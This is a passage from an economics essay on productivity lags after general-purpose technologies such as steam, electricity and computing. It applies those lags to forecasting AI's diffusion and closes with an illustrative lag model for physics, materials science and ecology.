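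The rule also fails across countries. Europeans could buy the same computers as Americans, but when American productivity growth rose in the late 1990s, average growth in the European Union fell. By 2001, more than fifty years after the invention of the transistor, Europe had still not seen a similar rise. Most of the difference in growth came from retail, wholesale trade and finance. Edquist and Henrekson suggest that the United States may have been quicker to make the institutional and political changes that computers required.

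History doesn't show where to look for the gains, either. In the 1920s, productivity grew by 5.1% a year in American manufacturing, but by only 3.5% among makers of electrical machinery. In the late 1990s, makers of computing and communications equipment had the fastest productivity growth in all six countries that Edquist and Henrekson studied. Part of this contrast may be due to how prices were measured, because some countries adjust computer prices for quality improvements, and nobody did this consistently for electric motors.

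Edquist and Henrekson expect each technology to follow its own course and do not claim to have found a law. They also point out that the three histories overlap, since power stations ran on steam and computers need electricity.

### Inferring lags for 166 countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) examine many more cases, with 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They find that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their "adoption lag" ends when a country starts using a technology, not when half of its potential users have it, so it is closer to a transfer lag, but between countries instead of fields.

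Records often begin long after a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from how its use grew. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a follow-up study, describes each country as following a common curve that can shift sideways or vertically. A country with few telephones may have got them late, which shifts its curve sideways, or it may have got them early and used them little, which shifts it down. The curve's shape helps to separate the two. Leaving out an adjustment for national income, the curve is

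$$\ln y = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t - T)$$

Here $y$ is the amount of the technology in use, $t$ is the year and $T$ is the year it arrived. Heavy use raises $a$, but the growth rate of $y$ is $b + c/(t - T)$, which doesn't depend on $a$. Suppose $b$ is 2% a year and $c$ is 1. If use is growing by 12% a year, the technology must have arrived 10 years ago, because subtracting $b$ leaves 10%, or $1/10$. If growth has slowed to 4%, it must have arrived 50 years ago.

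In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated $b$ and $c$ from American records and applied them to every other country. They found an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. For steam and motor ships, counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, this method gives lags of 25 years in the United States (arrival in 1813), 80 in Argentina (1868), 113 in Japan (1901) and 171 in Nigeria (1959).

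The method often fails. For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it put adoption more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those cases. War can also distort the curve. Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War, and the fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in its shipping.

Even the lags kept in the analysis have a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average is a poor forecast for any one technology. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%. Knowing what kind of technology AI is should therefore help a forecaster more than knowing the average.

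### Newer technologies arrive sooner

In the 2008 draft, countries adopted technologies 4.3 years faster for every ten years later that they were invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. These are some of their estimates:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
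| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

How far the trend can be extended depends on whether lags fall by a fixed number of years or by a fixed percentage. If they keep falling by 4.3 years a decade from the personal computer's 14, they reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006 and become negative for later ones, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend can't go on for ever. Fink and colleagues instead fit a percentage decline, under which lags never reach zero. For a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, their equation gives a lag of about 8 years.

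Part of the acceleration comes from the data ending in 2003. Comin and Hobijn included only countries with more than ten yearly observations, so a country had to have the internet by about 1993 to be counted. If the internet dates from 1983, no lag longer than about ten years could appear in the data. The decline in lags from ships to cars is better evidence, because slow countries had time to adopt those technologies and be counted.

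The year in which the data begin can also affect the measured lag. Fink and colleagues find a lag of 37 years for electric cars, with almost no variation between countries. They treat a 1973 prototype as the invention, so this lag puts the cars' arrival in 2010, the first year of their data.

Knowing when a technology was invented is little help in forecasting how quickly it will spread. Solar power and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but solar power took four times as long to spread. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, scalability and policy support explain why some energy technologies spread slowly. The transplant data cover only 24 countries and probably leave out many where few hospitals can perform the operation.

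Newer technologies reach countries sooner after their invention, but countries don't use them much more intensively. According to Fink and colleagues' equations, a technology invented a century later arrives with a 67% shorter lag, but countries use it only 12% more intensively. The internet took six years to reach the average country in their sample, yet developing economies used it only 44% as intensively as advanced ones. In surveys, AI use inside American firms is similarly widespread but light.

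### How much three cases can predict

If AI's productivity lag comes from the same distribution as those of steam, electricity and computing, it has a one-in-four chance of being shorter than all three and a one-in-four chance of being longer, because each of the four lags is equally likely to be the shortest or the longest. Even under this assumption, the range of the three earlier lags has only a 50% chance of containing AI's.

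The comparison is probably unfair because economists chose these cases knowing how they turned out, which Edquist and Henrekson call "ex post bias". They thought only the internal combustion engine was comparably important, but left it out because historians had written too little about its effect on productivity.

A forecaster who looks only at famous upheavals, such as those brought by steam and electricity, would overlook technologies that never spread, such as hydrogen fuel cells, and technologies that spread without an upheaval. Bekar and colleagues give lasers as an example of the second kind. Hospitals, shops and astronomers all use them, but they fitted into the existing economy without major restructuring.

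### Is "general purpose technology" a useful category?

The economic historian Alexander Field raised a more basic objection in 2011. He doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to belong in one category. A single-purpose tool, such as the cotton gin, can have enormous effects, while something with many uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, may hardly matter. Field also thought economists had misread the history of electricity by concentrating on the dynamo. In his view, the steam turbine was the critical innovation behind commercial electric power.

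Bekar and colleagues reply that a felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because it has close substitutes, whereas nothing can replace electricity in a computer. They accept that some specialised inventions have large effects, which their theory allows. They also agree that no single machine was the technology of electricity, which was an evolving body of knowledge that included dynamos, transformers and transmission lines. The turbine was an important complement.

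They answer the objection that the three histories are too different by arguing that all theories leave out detail. Economists group firms into monopolies and competitive industries, although no two firms are alike, because the grouping helps explain how firms behave. The category of general purpose technologies is similarly useful if it helps explain growth.

Bekar and colleagues defend the concept of a general-purpose technology well as economic theory, but their defence helps forecasters little. They concede that any starting date must be "somewhat arbitrary", and they deliberately leave effects on productivity out of their definition. AI could therefore meet all their criteria and still spread as smoothly as the laser or as slowly as steam. How much a laboratory has to change before it can use AI is a better guide to the lag than whether AI is a general-purpose technology.

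### Why AI might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their well-known 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that lags will be long. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect large economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

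Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses their phrase for one of two scenarios, and thinks that reality will fall somewhere between that and a rapid acceleration. He expects bottleneck tasks, which he calls weak links, to delay AI's effects without cancelling them. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he thinks growth in output per person could exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% over the past 150 years. (Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the paper.)

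In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson recalls the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Enthusiasts said the internet had made the old rules obsolete, while some economists replied that such technologies take decades to have a large effect. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right. But American productivity growth had already accelerated by then, so expecting decades was right only if the count started with the first computers rather than the web.

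DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, expects AI's productivity gains to come through many small changes. If so, economists may never agree on when the lag ended.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects modest gains for a different reason. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that earlier computers mostly made it faster to calculate and to find information, and that people could usually rely on the results. A spreadsheet could spread a typing error, but its arithmetic was reliable. AI produces work that looks finished but may be wrong in plausible ways, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check it. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". The net saving is the time AI saves in producing a draft minus the time people spend checking it.

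Frey cites a study of customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. The tasks were standardised and the answers easy to judge. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own software, AI tools made them about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That trial used the tools of early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

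The argument about checking is stronger than these numbers, and it fits AI's early success in mathematics. But in fields where a computer can do the checking, the burden can be close to zero. Frey's argument is therefore more useful for predicting which fields will benefit first than for showing that the overall gain will be small.

Frey also sees a danger in firms hiring fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts. These firms would save money at first but later lack people experienced enough to check the drafts. A scientific field that stopped training students in laboratory work could have the same problem, and its lag would then lengthen as AI improved.

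### Why AI might spread faster

Software avoids some of the costs that delayed the adoption of electric motors. Cotton-mill owners waited to electrify because new mills were expensive and getting cheaper. A laboratory that pays for a language model by the month has almost nothing to buy in advance, so falling prices give it no reason to wait.

That changes when AI requires expensive equipment. Suppose an automated laboratory costs $2 million, its price falls by 20% a year and the interest rate is 5%. By the same rule as for the mill, the laboratory must bring in $500,000 a year, or 25% of its price, for buying now to be better than waiting. Rapid progress in robotics could therefore delay purchases, even though it makes automated laboratories more useful in the long run.

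A general model also becomes available to every field at once. Corn breeders had to develop a new hybrid for Alabama, but an ecologist and a physicist can start using the same model the day it is released. The model may still lack the data needed to help the ecologist.

AI may also do some of the complementary work itself, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory. For example, a language model can write a program that connects an instrument to a database, or teach a chemist an unfamiliar method. The claim that AI can do some of this work is more plausible than the claim that generative AI needs no complementary investment. But a model can't shorten field observations that take several seasons, or make rival laboratories share their data.

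Some researchers reject the historical comparison. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that earlier technological revolutions did not accelerate growth, which would normally be a reason to expect the same of AI. But almost every standard theory in which growth comes from new ideas gives a substantial chance of explosive growth if AI can cheaply do most or all human work. The argument therefore applies to AI that can replace workers across the economy, not to a system that excels at protein chemistry but can't run a field survey.

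Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). AI research is a favourable case for automation because much of it consists of running programs on computers.

### If AI changes how people invent

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI mainly as the latest step in two centuries of automation, but add that it may also change how people create new ideas. If it does, the history of production technologies would be an incomplete guide to how AI will spread.

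In a 2021 article, Crafts argued that the "invention of a new method of invention" was more central to the Industrial Revolution than rapid productivity growth in the short run. The new method sped up technological progress in the long run, and Crafts thought AI might do the same by making research and development more productive.

A technology of this kind can be very important even if it barely shows in the statistics at first. Suppose AI permanently raises economic growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. Output would be only 5% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, but 28% higher after fifty. Someone who measured the effect after ten years might wrongly conclude that it was minor.

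Galor's *The Third Great Transition* (2026) proposes a more abrupt change. In his theory, AI keeps improving in absolute terms, but productivity grows at a steady rate because AI's advances bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier. Eventually AI crosses a cognitive threshold and can innovate without people. Growth then either settles at a much higher rate or keeps accelerating.

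If Galor is right, the smooth curves that economists fitted to earlier technologies would be misleading, because most of AI's effect would come after the threshold. But his theory is hard to test in advance, because it predicts steady productivity growth before the threshold, and we would see the same growth if AI never reached it. A better test would look directly at AI's ability to do research on its own, including in sciences where it has to choose and interpret experiments.

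### An illustrative estimate for three fields

Forecasters can also break a lag into steps and estimate how long each one takes. Historical lags are rarely broken down this way, so all the durations in this example are assumptions.

Suppose a general language model with extra training can do expert research in protein chemistry, and scientists apply it to theoretical physics, materials science and ecology. The lag for each new field ends when one research group in that field uses the system routinely and has confirmed at least one of its results.

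The group can gather data, build testing capacity and train people at the same time, so only the slowest of these three counts. It then has to test the system's proposals and reorganise its work around what it learns:

$$\text{lag} = \max(\text{data},\ \text{testing capacity},\ \text{skills}) + \text{tests} + \text{reorganisation}$$

The table gives the assumed time for each step in months.

| Step | Theoretical physics | Materials science | Ecology |
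|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 (papers and solved problems) | 24 (compositions and measured properties) | 60 (repeated surveys of the same sites) |
| Testing capacity | 3 (precise definitions and expert reviewers) | 36 (an automated laboratory) | 24 (field plots and sensors) |
| Skills | 6 (posing problems and judging answers) | 12 (running experiments with the system) | 24 (statistics and programming) |
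| Tests | 3 (three rounds of one month) | 12 (four rounds of three months) | 36 (three yearly rounds) |
| Reorganisation | 3 (routine checking of results) | 12 (new laboratory schedules) | 12 (shared methods across sites) |
| **Total lag** | **12** | **60** | **108** |

In ecology, for example, the longest preparatory step takes 60 months, and adding 36 and 12 gives 108 months, or nine years. The next table shows how many months each field would save if one step took half as long and the others stayed the same.

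| Step halved | Theoretical physics | Materials science | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Testing capacity | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Skills | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Reorganisation | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

The forecast depends most on how long it takes to get ecological data ready. If suitable survey records already existed and took only six months to prepare, the ecology lag would fall from nine years to six. Training and testing capacity would then be the slowest preparations, at 24 months each, so speeding up only one of them would not shorten the lag further.

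In materials science, halving the time it takes to build the laboratory shortens construction by 18 months but the total by only 12, because gathering data then becomes the longest step. A funder who paid for faster construction without also paying for data would save less time than expected.

The same model can be used to test the claim that AI will do much of the complementary work itself. If AI halves the time for every step in physics, the lag there falls from 12 months to 6. In materials science, if it halves the time only for data, skills and reorganisation, the lag falls from 60 months to 54. In ecology, where the data come from fieldwork, if it halves the time only for skills and reorganisation, the lag falls from 108 months to 102.

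Uncertainty about how long each step takes would lengthen these estimates. If two parallel preparations each have an equal and independent chance of taking 12 or 36 months, each takes 24 months on average. But both finish in 12 months only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the group waits 36 months, so the average wait is 30 months. A forecast that uses only the average time for each step will therefore tend to be too short, especially in a field that has to prepare many things at once.
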